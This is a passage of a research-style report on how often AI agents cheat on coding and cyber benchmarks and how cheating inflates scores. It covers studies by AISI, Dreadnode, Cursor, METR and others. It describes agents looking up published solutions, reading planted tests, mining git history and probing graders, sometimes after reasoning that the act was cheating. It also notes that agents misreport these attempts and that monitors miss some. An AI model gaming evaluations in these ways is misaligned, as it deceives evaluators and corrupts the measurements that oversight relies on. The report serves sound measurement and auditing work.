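| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The standard error of each rate is roughly 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points if the runs are independent, so the differences among the three OpenAI models could be due to chance. The agents searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that weren't the target, or probed the evaluation software for the answer. Some tried several methods in one run.

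These rates may not apply to ordinary coding tasks. In a cyber task, the agent has to attack a computer, which makes it easier to attack the wrong one. Published solutions to hacking puzzles are also often easy to find. An agent fixing a bug in an offline container has fewer opportunities to attack the wrong computer or look up a solution.

AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because its monitor can miss attempts. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on known examples of cheating to estimate how many it misses. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand for the capability results it publishes. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in those results without being caught. That is reassuring, but AISI would not know about a cheat that both the monitor and the human reviewers missed.

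Asking models about their attempts afterward worked poorly. They did not consistently acknowledge the attempts and described them as wrong less than half the time. They often admitted the action but said it was allowed, which AISI thinks could be a genuine misunderstanding. Even an honest answer can therefore lead an evaluator to miscount.

The visible reasoning was not much better evidence, because it often didn't mention the cheating. AISI could check this in only three models because it lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Opus 4.7 adjusts how much reasoning it writes at each step, and it rarely wrote any for the action that counted as cheating. In other cases, the reasoning discussed whether an action would be cheating, and the model then took it anyway. Reviewers can use incriminating reasoning to help identify cheating, but they can't assume that a run without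 it was honest.

AISI's tests found no relationship between how capable a model was and how often it tried to cheat. AISI attributes much of the behavior to how developers train each model. NIST cites an earlier study by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic in which more capable models generally cheated more. The tasks in that study were impossible to pass honestly, so more skilled models could use their skill to pass more often only by cheating more successfully.

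### A prompt experiment with 22 models

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a study from the security company Dreadnode, compared different instructions, which AISI's study didn't do. It ran 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench puzzles under three prompts, for a total of 1,518 runs. Agents had internet access and search tools throughout. One prompt contained no rule about cheating. The standard prompt told the agent to solve the puzzle legitimately, without searching for the solution or reading the flag from the evaluation's own files. The severe prompt listed the forbidden actions, said that the evaluation was monitored, and threatened automatic failure even for a correct flag.

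All 1,518 transcripts went through a four-stage audit. An AI judge read each one in full, and a program then searched it for suspicious patterns. The judge re-examined every case where the two results differed, and a person decided any that were still unresolved. Kouremetis and colleagues added the program because the judge had missed cheating in transcripts longer than about 100 messages. The program alone would have raised many false alarms, since reading a flag file is sometimes part of a legitimate attack on the target.

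The results cover 1,495 of the runs, because one model ended most of its runs under the standard prompt almost immediately. The pass rates under the two stricter prompts are calculated from the published totals.

| Average over all models | No rule | Standard prompt | Severe prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a cheating attempt | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Pass rate | 41.5% | 42.2% | 36.6% |
| Solve rate | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |

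The 33.0% and the 8.5% measure somewhat different behavior. Without a rule, an agent that used its search tool to find a published solution was cheating by NIST's definition but not disobeying an instruction, whereas under the severe prompt the same search broke an explicit rule. Part of the drop probably came from agents learning what the evaluators wanted, which is also CAISI's reason for stating rules clearly.

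The prompts could have raised the solve rate without making models more skilled, because a run with a cheated pass doesn't count as a solve even if the agent could have found the flag honestly. Without a rule, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 puzzles but cheated on 11 of them. Under the standard prompt, it passed 20 and cheated on none, so it could evidently solve many of the puzzles it had cheated on.

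The severe wording may reduce performance, since Opus 4.8 solved only 14 puzzles under it. According to Kouremetis and colleagues, that drop is larger than the roughly four tasks by which two runs of the same model might differ by chance. But with so many models, a few large changes are likely by chance, and each model attempted each puzzle only once per prompt.

Models responded very differently to the prompts. Under the severe prompt, Opus 4.8's rate of attempted cheating fell from 65.2% of puzzles to zero, while Grok 4.20's fell only from 52.2% to 43.5%. Eight models still passed at least one puzzle by cheating under that prompt. Models searched the web for solutions in 25 runs, down from 161, but probed the evaluation's infrastructure in 20, up from 15. Seven models probed it under the severe prompt but not when they were given no rule. Kouremetis and colleagues take this as a sign that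 prompts may redirect some cheating instead of stopping it, and recommend prompts as a low-effort first layer in addition to technical controls.

### Earlier audits and the harness

Earlier audits of Cybench found much less cheating. CAISI detected it in about 0.3% of its logs. In April 2026, the Meerkat study by Stein, Brown and colleagues found it in 16 of 464 successful runs, or 3.4%, and in only four models. Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the gap partly to their broader count, which includes failed attempts, probing of the infrastructure, and searches that named a particular puzzle or contest. They also think the prompts in other evaluations may already have discouraged cheating. Because the audits used such different methods, comparing them can't show whether cheating became more common over time.

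Audits also have to cover the harness, because it could put the answer in the model's prompt, either on purpose or by automatically loading a leftover file. The model could then pass without searching for anything, and its commands would look normal, so a reviewer would have to read everything the harness sent to the model to notice. This matters most on leaderboards where developers submit results from their own harnesses.

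### Looking for an answer that isn't there

Even when a sandbox contains no answer, agents may look for one. Gui gave nine models 20 tasks from Linux, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM, with three runs per task. None of the tasks came from a public benchmark. Gui cut the sandbox off from the network and removed the fixes from it. Agents could read and analyze the code but not change it.

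Gui sorted the suspicious behavior into three kinds:

| What the agent looked for | Severity |
|---|---|
| Later versions of the project, in its listed history or online | Low |
| Deleted or unlisted versions in Git's internal storage | High |
| A newer copy or the hidden tests elsewhere on the computer, or ways past the sandbox's limits | Critical |

The first kind is the least severe because developers can have honest reasons to look at newer versions. The second requires specialized knowledge that ordinary work seldom calls for. The third goes beyond the project, and on a developer's own computer it could expose private files or passwords. Gui did not count routine browsing of the full history, or a fix the model remembered from training.

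Nearly every model looked for the answer on at least one task. The models usually tried to solve the task themselves first and searched for the answer when they got stuck. In one run, a DeepSeek model reasoned that benchmarks often copy a repository and that the fix might still be in it. It searched several places, found nothing and settled on its own plan. In another, a GLM model recalled that the fix existed and tried to download it. When that failed, it worked out the fix from the code.

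MiniMax M3.1 Flash showed at least one of these behaviors on nine of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks. Kimi K2.7 did so on only one, a build problem where inspecting the installed packages was probably ordinary engineering. Gui's method flagged Claude Opus 4.8 only on that same task. But Opus 4.8 had the highest rate of cheating attempts in the Dreadnode experiment without a rule, when it had a search tool and published solutions were online. A model's rate in one setting can therefore be a poor guide to its rate in another.

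These results don't show how common such searches are in general, because Gui chose tasks hard enough to provoke them. Gui also concludes that harder tasks drew more attempts, but measures difficulty by how much results varied between runs. That measure is high for tasks a model sometimes solves and low for tasks it always fails. So attempts were more common on tasks near the limit of the models' ability, which aren't necessarily the hardest.

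Gui argues that the behavior is a "learned shortcut", acquired when developers trained the models in environments that leaked the answers. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever passes the tests, so a model that often found the fix during training would probably learn to look for it. Every model in the study had the same tools and instructions, so the differences between them probably come from the models themselves. A learned habit would also explain why models search a sandbox that contains no answer.

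The learned-shortcut explanation is plausible, but the study shows only that models look for answers. It doesn't establish why, because it doesn't compare training conditions. A direct test would train one copy of a model in leaky environments and another in sealed ones, then give both the same sealed tasks. Other explanations remain possible. Developers often check whether someone has already fixed a bug, and a model could learn this from ordinary text about programming. It could also work out from general knowledge of benchmarks that the fix might be nearby, as the DeepSeek model's reasoning suggests.

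### Planted shortcuts

Reviewers have to judge whether an action was cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) reduced the need for judgment by planting a shortcut and recording its use. The reference solution and the tests were in a folder inside the agent's sandbox, with a note explaining what they were. Monitoring software recorded every time anything read or changed the planted files.

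A script converted all 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 in this way. Five models then attempted each task once under each of five prompts. These 2,225 runs cost about $2,500. The table shows the percentage of completed runs in which the monitor detected access.

| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Told of an information leak | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
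|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

For four of the models, a general warning cut the rate by about half, and more specific warnings nearly eliminated the behavior. Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic, because evaluators can't describe a weakness they don't know about. Terminal-Bench 3.0 also tells agents not to cheat.

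Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files more often after the general warning than without one, but with one run per task, the 12-point rise could be chance. When the prompt named the forbidden kinds of file, the rate dropped to 7.0%. That drop is much too large to be chance, so explicit rules did reduce how often Gemini opened the files, though it still sometimes did.

The alarm depends much less on judgment than an AI reviewer does, but it detects only the planted shortcut. An agent that exploited another weakness would count as honest, so Roth and colleagues call their rates a lower bound on cheating.

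That is less certain for the runs without a warning, because opening a file isn't always cheating. Roth and colleagues describe the note as telling agents not to explore the folder, but the text they reproduce only explains what the folder contains. An agent that opened the files may therefore not have broken a stated rule. It might also have opened them during a broad search of the project. Under the general warning, half of the first accesses came in the first quarter of the run, when an agent might still be exploring.

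Transcripts help separate these cases. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 said in its final report that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them. In another, GLM-5.2 had been told not to read the folder's contents and reasoned that running the files might still be allowed. The monitor flagged both runs the same way, but the second is much clearer evidence of evading a rule. Planted files can also provide known cases to measure how much an AI reviewer misses, but a reviewer that catches them may still miss less obvious cheating.

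Roth and colleagues also ran four of the models on 100 samples from each of two other cheating benchmarks. The models cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks in ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions, and on at most 2% of those in EvilGenie, by Gabor and colleagues. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most often on the planted files and least often on ImpossibleBench. The available shortcuts therefore strongly affect how often models cheat and can even change how the models rank.

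### Gray Swan's tracker

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of newer models on 17 benchmarks. One benchmark covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The results for Claude and Grok below come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), which also reports the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

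| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. The definition of cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing boundaries in ways that have little to do with a grade. For example, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using. The cheating rates therefore describe how agents behave at work more broadly, and evaluators can't use them to estimate how many passes on a coding benchmark were undeserved.

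They also can't show whether models have improved since the July studies, which used different models, tasks and definitions. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so outsiders can't easily check what counted as cheating.

The small number of scenarios matters most near the top of the table. If an agent cheats in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24, its average is 4%. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models could therefore come from a single scenario. The gap between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash would require large differences in at least 16 scenarios.

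## How much cheating inflates scores

Knowing how often an agent cheats isn't enough to correct its score. An agent that cheated in 15% of its runs might have been able to solve all of those tasks honestly, or none of them.

### Three ways to count a cheated run

Suppose an agent makes 100 runs and passes 60 of them, 15 by cheating. An evaluator can count those 15 runs as failures, count them as successes, or leave them out.

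| Cheated runs | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 45 / 100 | 45% |
| Count as successes | 60 / 100 | 60% |
| Left out | 45 / 85 | 53% |

The 45% is the solve rate with cheated tasks counted as failures, which is the right number for someone who would reject the cheated work. It can understate the agent's skill, as the Dreadnode experiment showed, because the agent may have been able to do some of those tasks without cheating.

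The 60% is the pass rate, which overstates the agent's skill unless the agent could have solved all 15 tasks honestly.

The 53% pass rate covers only the runs without cheating. It is a good estimate of overall skill only if, without cheating, the agent would have solved the tasks it cheated on at about the same rate, or about eight of the 15. Agents that cheat when they get stuck would solve fewer. If this agent could have solved only three, its score without cheating would have been 48%.

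Failed attempts to cheat complicate the third method. If the agent also tried to cheat in 10 of its 40 failed runs, leaving out every run with an attempt gives 45 / 75, or 60%, the same score as accepting all the cheated passes. The agent may also have been able to do some of those 10 tasks but failed because it spent its time looking for a shortcut.

### The 50% time horizon

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the choice between these methods changed the result by a factor of more than 20. METR reports a time horizon instead of a pass rate. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task at which an agent should succeed half the time. Length is the time a human expert needs, so the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent can work on its own.

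For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. The agent then makes six runs at each task. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results, which can be written as:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon (the value of t at which p is 50%), and b sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

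GPT-5's horizon, the task length at which its overall success rate was estimated at 50%, was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its success rate varied widely among tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Horizons also aren't a direct measure of skill. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AI systems. Among tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for the AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

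### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model obtained information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. METR normally marks cheating attempts as failures, but it published estimates for all three methods of scoring them.

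| Cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

The estimates are so far apart because a long horizon depends mostly on the longest tasks. In a simplified case where b is 1 and every task takes a person 16 hours, the formula becomes h = 16 × p / (1 − p). A pass rate of 45% then gives a horizon of 13 hours, 60% gives 24 hours, and 90% gives 144 hours. If an agent passes nearly every task, its pass rate never drops to 50% within the range of task lengths tested, so its horizon comes from extending the curve beyond the longest task.

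When it released this version of the suite, METR (2026) reported that only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. It had measured human times for five of those and used estimates for the others. How evaluators count a few cheated runs on these long tasks can therefore change the result a great deal.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks, which rules out the two larger estimates. Leaving out the cheating attempts also removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval. The 11.3-hour estimate is within the reliable range, but it depends on the assumptions that METR found all the cheating and that the model would have failed wherever it cheated.

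Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. That may be a fair comparison of how much honest work the models did on these tasks, but not of what they could do, unless GPT-5.6 Sol would have failed the tasks on which it cheated.

To judge whether the model was dangerously capable, METR relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that the model was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks. It therefore did not expect the model to fully automate AI research or to meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

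This evidence is less direct than a measurement. The other benchmark scores came from the model's developer and may also have included cheating, and a trend can't show whether a particular model departs from it. OpenAI also had to approve METR's text before publication. METR says it understood the approval requirement as a check for confidential information and changed no conclusions because of it, but it says the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

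METR has since used other evidence as well. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, it judged the model's progress on verifiable tasks mainly by one research task, a questionnaire answered by Anthropic, and an interview with a researcher there. In November 2026, it updated the time horizon with tasks that take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks extend the measure's range, but evaluators still have to decide how to count runs in which the model cheated.

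### Cursor's sealed reruns

Evaluators can also remove the opportunity to cheat and run the benchmark again. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) describes how Cursor, which makes a coding tool, did this on SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar set with several programming languages. In the standard setup, agents had internet access and could read the project's history. The sealed setup removed the history until grading and blocked network access except to a list of package registries.

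| Model | Pro, standard | Pro, sealed | Multilingual, standard | Multilingual, sealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 79.2% | 71.6% |

"Max" is the highest reasoning setting. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point on either benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 lost between 1.1 and 3.8 points on Multilingual, depending on the reasoning setting.

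Because the losses were so uneven, sealing also changed the models' rankings and the gaps between them. Among the 18 combinations of model and reasoning setting that Jain lists for Multilingual, Composer 2.5 was ninth in the standard setup and last in the sealed one. Opus 4.8 Max's lead over Opus 4.6 Max shrank from 14.8 points to 6.0.

Cursor has a commercial interest in these results because it sells Composer 2.5 and prefers its own benchmark, CursorBench, which uses private repositories. However, it reported that Composer had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, and it says it doesn't treat the model's standard score on that benchmark as reliable. A company trying to flatter its product would be unlikely to publish that.

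A more serious problem is that sealing also removes legitimate help, such as online documentation. Cursor removed the whole commit history, including commits from before the bug fix, which can show why code was written a certain way. Some of Opus 4.8 Max's 14.1-point drop on Pro could therefore come from losing information it was entitled to use.

The results for Opus 4.6 suggest that losing access to documentation and old commits explains little of the gap. If these tasks depended on them, that model should have lost more than a point. But newer models may make better use of such help, and with several hundred tasks, a real loss of three or four points could go unnoticed. Jain calls the gap a proxy for the combined effect of closing the leaks, which seems right. For Opus 4.8 Max and Composer 2.5, the gap is probably mostly due to cheating, but comparing the two setups can't show the exact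 share.

The size of the gap also depends on Cursor's setup. Agents tried to cheat more when the prompt told them to work without stopping. Cursor also used SWE-bench environments from before the benchmark removed later commits from them. Evaluators with newer environments would probably see less copying from the commit history, but most of the copying in Cursor's runs came from the web.

The sealed scores may themselves be too high, because package registries and the model's training data can still supply the fix.

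### Cheating that barely changed the success rate

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) scores correctness and cheating separately. Its tasks, such as finding the cause of a fault in server logs or training a small prediction model, can all be solved honestly, but the environment also offers shortcuts, such as a file with precomputed answers. A grader outside the sandbox recomputes the results to check correctness, and a separate program searches the run's logs for signs of cheating. A run can therefore be correct and still count as an exploit, for example if the agent copied the right answer.

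Thaman tested 13 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. On standard tasks, the share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% to 13.9%. These are some of the results:

| Model | Correct | Exploits, standard tasks | Exploits, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
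| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The two DeepSeek models started from the same base model. R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning and V3's mainly on imitating examples, so this later training probably explains much of the difference between them. The comparison can't isolate reinforcement learning as the cause, because other parts of the training differed too.

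The cheating rate rose on the hard tasks for all 13 models, even though the same shortcuts were available. If this is typical, scores that leave out cheated runs are usually too high.

Thaman then hardened the environment by protecting the grading files, restricting file access, checking each step, and randomizing intermediate results. Averaged over all models and tasks, the exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate went from 83.2% to 82.8%. (The 13 rates for standard tasks average only about 4.6%, so the 6.5% probably includes harder or longer tasks.)

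After the hardening, the exploit rate fell by 5.7 points, but the success rate fell by only 0.4 points, a drop small enough that it could be chance. One reason is that the grader was already strict. Agents that invented results failed the recomputation before the hardening too, so their cheating had never raised the success rate. Other agents probably solved the task honestly once the shortcut was gone, as o3 did on a log-searching task when it could no longer reach the precomputed answers. On a benchmark with a weaker grader, the same amount of cheating could have raised scores much more.

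### What reruns and transcripts can establish

Cursor used both methods on Opus 4.8 Max, so its results show how different their answers can be. An AI auditor read 731 transcripts from SWE-bench Pro without knowing which runs had passed. It judged that the agent had retrieved the known fix in 63% of the successful runs instead of working it out. Assuming these are the runs behind the 87.1% score, and that the auditor was right, the three ways of counting give:

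| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Retrieved fixes count as successes | 87.1% |
| Retrieved fixes count as failures | about 32% |
| Passes with retrieved fixes left out | about 71% |
| Sealed rerun | 73.0% |

Counting the retrieved fixes as failures would have given the model less than half the score it earned in the sealed rerun. If sealing changed nothing else, the model solved about three quarters of the tasks for which it had previously looked up the answer, so it evidently hadn't needed to look up many of those fixes.

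Leaving out the cheated passes gives a score close to the sealed one here, but that may be luck. The method works only if the model would do about as well without cheating on those tasks as it does on the others, which nobody can tell from the transcripts. A rerun tests this directly, and it also removes the effect of cheating that reviewers missed, as long as the agent used a route that the evaluator closed.

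Undetected cheating can be a large part of the total. Thaman checked 50 runs that the program had not flagged and found no exploits, but a sample of 50 can't rule out exploits in up to about 6% of unflagged runs. The program flagged only 6.5% of all runs, so the true rate could be nearly twice as high.

Evaluators need transcripts to learn which of the original runs involved cheating, how the agent cheated, and whether it broke a stated rule, because a rerun can't show any of this. Transcripts also show which routes to close. Cursor's auditor found that the agent had obtained the fix from the web in 57% of all its runs and from the project's history in 9%, and the sealed setup blocks both routes. Evaluators can also use transcripts to distinguish an agent that read a library's documentation from one that copied the answer, while a sealed setup may block both sources.

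Neither method reliably detects a fix that the model remembers from training, since the transcript may look like ordinary work.

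## Reporting what agents can and cannot solve

Even after evaluators decide which passes to accept as solves, their descriptions of the results can be ambiguous. "The agent can do this task" might mean that it succeeded every time or only once in twenty tries, and "the agent can't do it" often means only that it failed a few times.

### Five claims about one task

| Claim | What it takes to support it |
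|---|---|
| The agent solved the task once | One pass that holds up when someone reviews the transcript |
| The agent usually solves it | Enough solves to rule out a success rate of half or less |
| The agent solved it every time | A solve in every run, plus the number of runs |
| The agent did not solve it in n tries | n valid runs without a solve |
| The model cannot solve it | More than any number of runs can provide |

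A single solve shows that an agent can do a task, unless it remembered the answer. Showing that it usually succeeds takes more evidence than it might seem. An agent with a 50% success rate would get at least six solves in eight runs about 14% of the time, so six out of eight is weak evidence. It would get at least seven only 3.5% of the time. Even eight out of eight is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 69%.

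Failed runs don't prove that a model cannot solve a task. They test the model in one harness, with one prompt and one budget, and the same model might succeed with others. Evaluators can gather evidence that success is unlikely, but they can't try every combination.

### One try, any of k tries, all k tries

The success rate in one try, often written pass@1, is the average share of runs that succeed. The chance that at least one of k runs succeeds is pass@k, and the chance that all k succeed is pass^k. For a task with c solves in n runs, the usual estimates are:

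pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose an agent attempts a task eight times and succeeds in four of the runs. There are 56 ways to pick three of the eight runs, and 52 of them include at least one success. The estimated chance of solving the task at least once in three tries, pass@3, is therefore 52/56, or 93%. Only four of the picks contain three successes, so pass^3, the estimated chance of solving it in all three tries, is 4/56, or 7%.

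| Task | Solves in 8 runs | One try | At least one of 3 | All 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 4 | 50% | 93% | 7% |
| C | 1 | 12.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
| D | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | | 41% | 58% | 27% |

An evaluator could report 27%, 41% or 58% from the same 32 runs depending on the measure, so a score means little unless the evaluator names the measure used. Pass@k suits work where someone can easily recognize a correct result and discard the rest. It also suits tests of dangerous skills, since an attacker can keep trying. Pass^k is better for work that nobody will check.

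Nguyen's baseline agent passed 35% of the tasks at least once in eight repeats, but only 8% all eight times.

Two models with the same average can also succeed on different tasks. In July 2026, Snorkel AI (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved 33 tasks, or 34.7%, in one try on its Senior SWE-Bench. Only 13 tasks were solved by all three models, and 55 were solved by at least one. Each model therefore missed 22 tasks that another one solved. Some of this difference is probably luck, because a second run of the same model wouldn't solve exactly the same 33 tasks either.

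### What zero successes show

If an agent's true success rate on a task is p and its runs are independent, it will fail n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that remains compatible with n failures at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

highest compatible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a success | Highest compatible success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
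| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

After eight failures in eight runs, a true solve rate of 31% is unlikely but still possible, because an agent with that rate would fail all eight runs about once in twenty sets. This makes 31% the one-sided 95% upper bound, while a two-sided 95% interval reaches 37%. For larger numbers of runs with no successes, 3/n is a good approximation of the one-sided bound, where n is the number of runs.

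Few evaluations repeat a task often enough to get the limit down to a few percent. *Real-SWE*, a benchmark built on private company code, repeats tasks more than most. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports 640 runs on ten tasks across eight combinations of model and harness, which works out to eight runs per task for each combination. The leader, Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, resolved the task in 38.8% of its runs. If it failed all eight runs of a task, its true success rate on that task could still be as high as 31%.

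The formula accounts only for failures due to chance. If all eight runs failed because the task is broken, they are no more informative than one run, and adding more runs wouldn't help.

### Other reasons for failure

| Explanation | How evaluators check it |
|---|---|
| Broken task | Run a known correct solution in the same environment and audit the tests |
| Refusal | Count refusals separately from failed attempts |
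| Timeout or cut-off reply | Report how many runs hit a limit, then rerun them with a higher one |
| Weak harness | Run the same model in a different harness |
| Budget too small | Raise the budget until the score stops improving |

Reports differ in how many of these they address. Terminal-Bench 4.0 covers nearly all of them, with repaired tasks, calibrated limits and an account of the errors that remain. A failure on a remaining task therefore probably wasn't caused by a lack of time, though some failures are refusals. The public record also shows which user bug reports the team accepted and which it judged false alarms.

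### ProgramBench

Tasks that ask an agent to rebuild an entire program are a hard test of these distinctions, because agents often get close without finishing. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to rebuild 200 open-source programs, from small command-line tools to the database SQLite, the PHP interpreter and FFmpeg. The agent gets the documentation and the compiled program, which it can run but not read. It has no internet access and can write the replacement in any language.

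Hidden tests then compare the two programs' behavior, such as what they print and which files they create. An AI agent with access to the original program's source code wrote the tests by probing that program. The median task has 770 tests. A run counts as resolved only if it passes every test and the evaluators find no cheating.

No model resolved a single task. These are the results for five of the nine:

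| Model | Tasks with at least 95% of tests passed | Average calls to the model | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.0% | 93 | $3.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.5% | 260 | $11.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 475 | $27.09 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% | 94 | $1.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 16 | $0.33 |

Each model attempted each of the 200 tasks once, for 1,800 runs in total. No model fully rebuilt any program, which is good evidence that each would fully rebuild fewer than about 1.5% of similar programs under the same conditions. But because each model had only one attempt per program, the results are almost no evidence of whether it could rebuild a particular program if it tried again.

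Yang and colleagues audited all 200 tasks to rule out broken ones and found no test that uses an undocumented option. The agent can also run the original to find out what result a test requires. But the problems that Vetto found in the released tasks are more serious when a perfect score is required, since one bad test among 770 is enough to make a task impossible.

The six-hour time limit explains little of the result. Agents reached it in only 34 runs (1.9%) and submitted their work voluntarily in the rest. But 29 of those 34 runs were Opus 4.6's, so that model might have done somewhat better with more time.

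The harness and the budget are harder to dismiss. Yang and colleagues conclude that the limits did not artificially constrain the models, since the agents rarely reached them, but an agent can stop long before it has done all it could. GPT-5.4 used a median of 17 commands per task and wrote nearly all of its code in one edit. It might have done much better in a harness that sent it back to compare its program with the original. All nine models ran in the same simple harness, mini-SWE-agent, which makes the comparison fair but doesn't test whether a different harness would improve the results.

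A poor choice of programming language can also worsen a model's performance. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment but barred agents from using the original program's language, to make memorized code less useful. The two Opus models did worse, but all three GPT models improved by 4.2%. Choosing a language is part of the task, so the GPT models' earlier failures still count, but they don't show that the models were unable to write the program.

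In another variation, Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access and told them not to cheat. A panel of nine AI judges flagged 36% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's tasks, 21% of Opus 4.6's and 20% of Gemini 3 Flash's, mostly because the agents had looked up the source code. The judges disagreed with one another on 40% to 57% of these models' tasks. Yang and colleagues kept the benchmark offline because cheating was so common and detection so unreliable.

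Every model in the paper now has stronger successors, so the paper's scores of zero do not show the limit of what current agents can solve. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ProgramBench* page, which collects results for 12 models, still lists the benchmark as unsaturated.

### MirrorCode

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, poses the same kind of problem with much larger budgets. It has 25 target programs, including Unix utilities, bioinformatics tools and language interpreters. Agents again work offline without the source code. They can see some of the tests and use a tool to score their work on those, but an average of 34% of the tests are hidden. A task is solved only if the new program's output exactly matches the original's on every test.

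When the benchmark launched in mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 56%, and every model failed the most complex tasks, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could rebuild only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility, according to the release, as quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026). Anthropic has released several stronger models since Opus 4.7, so the 56% figure is already old, though Epoch AI describes the benchmark as not fully solved.

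Opus 4.7 fully rebuilt no programs on ProgramBench but solved more than half of the tasks on MirrorCode. Its runs cost an average of $3.81 per task on ProgramBench and $251 on a single MirrorCode task. Budget may explain much of the gap, but not all of it, because the two sets contain different programs and MirrorCode shows agents most of the tests. The ProgramBench result therefore didn't mean that Opus 4.7 couldn't rebuild a program.

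MirrorCode's own scores depend on the configuration too. Epoch AI warns that its leaderboard isn't directly comparable with the paper:

| | Paper | Leaderboard |
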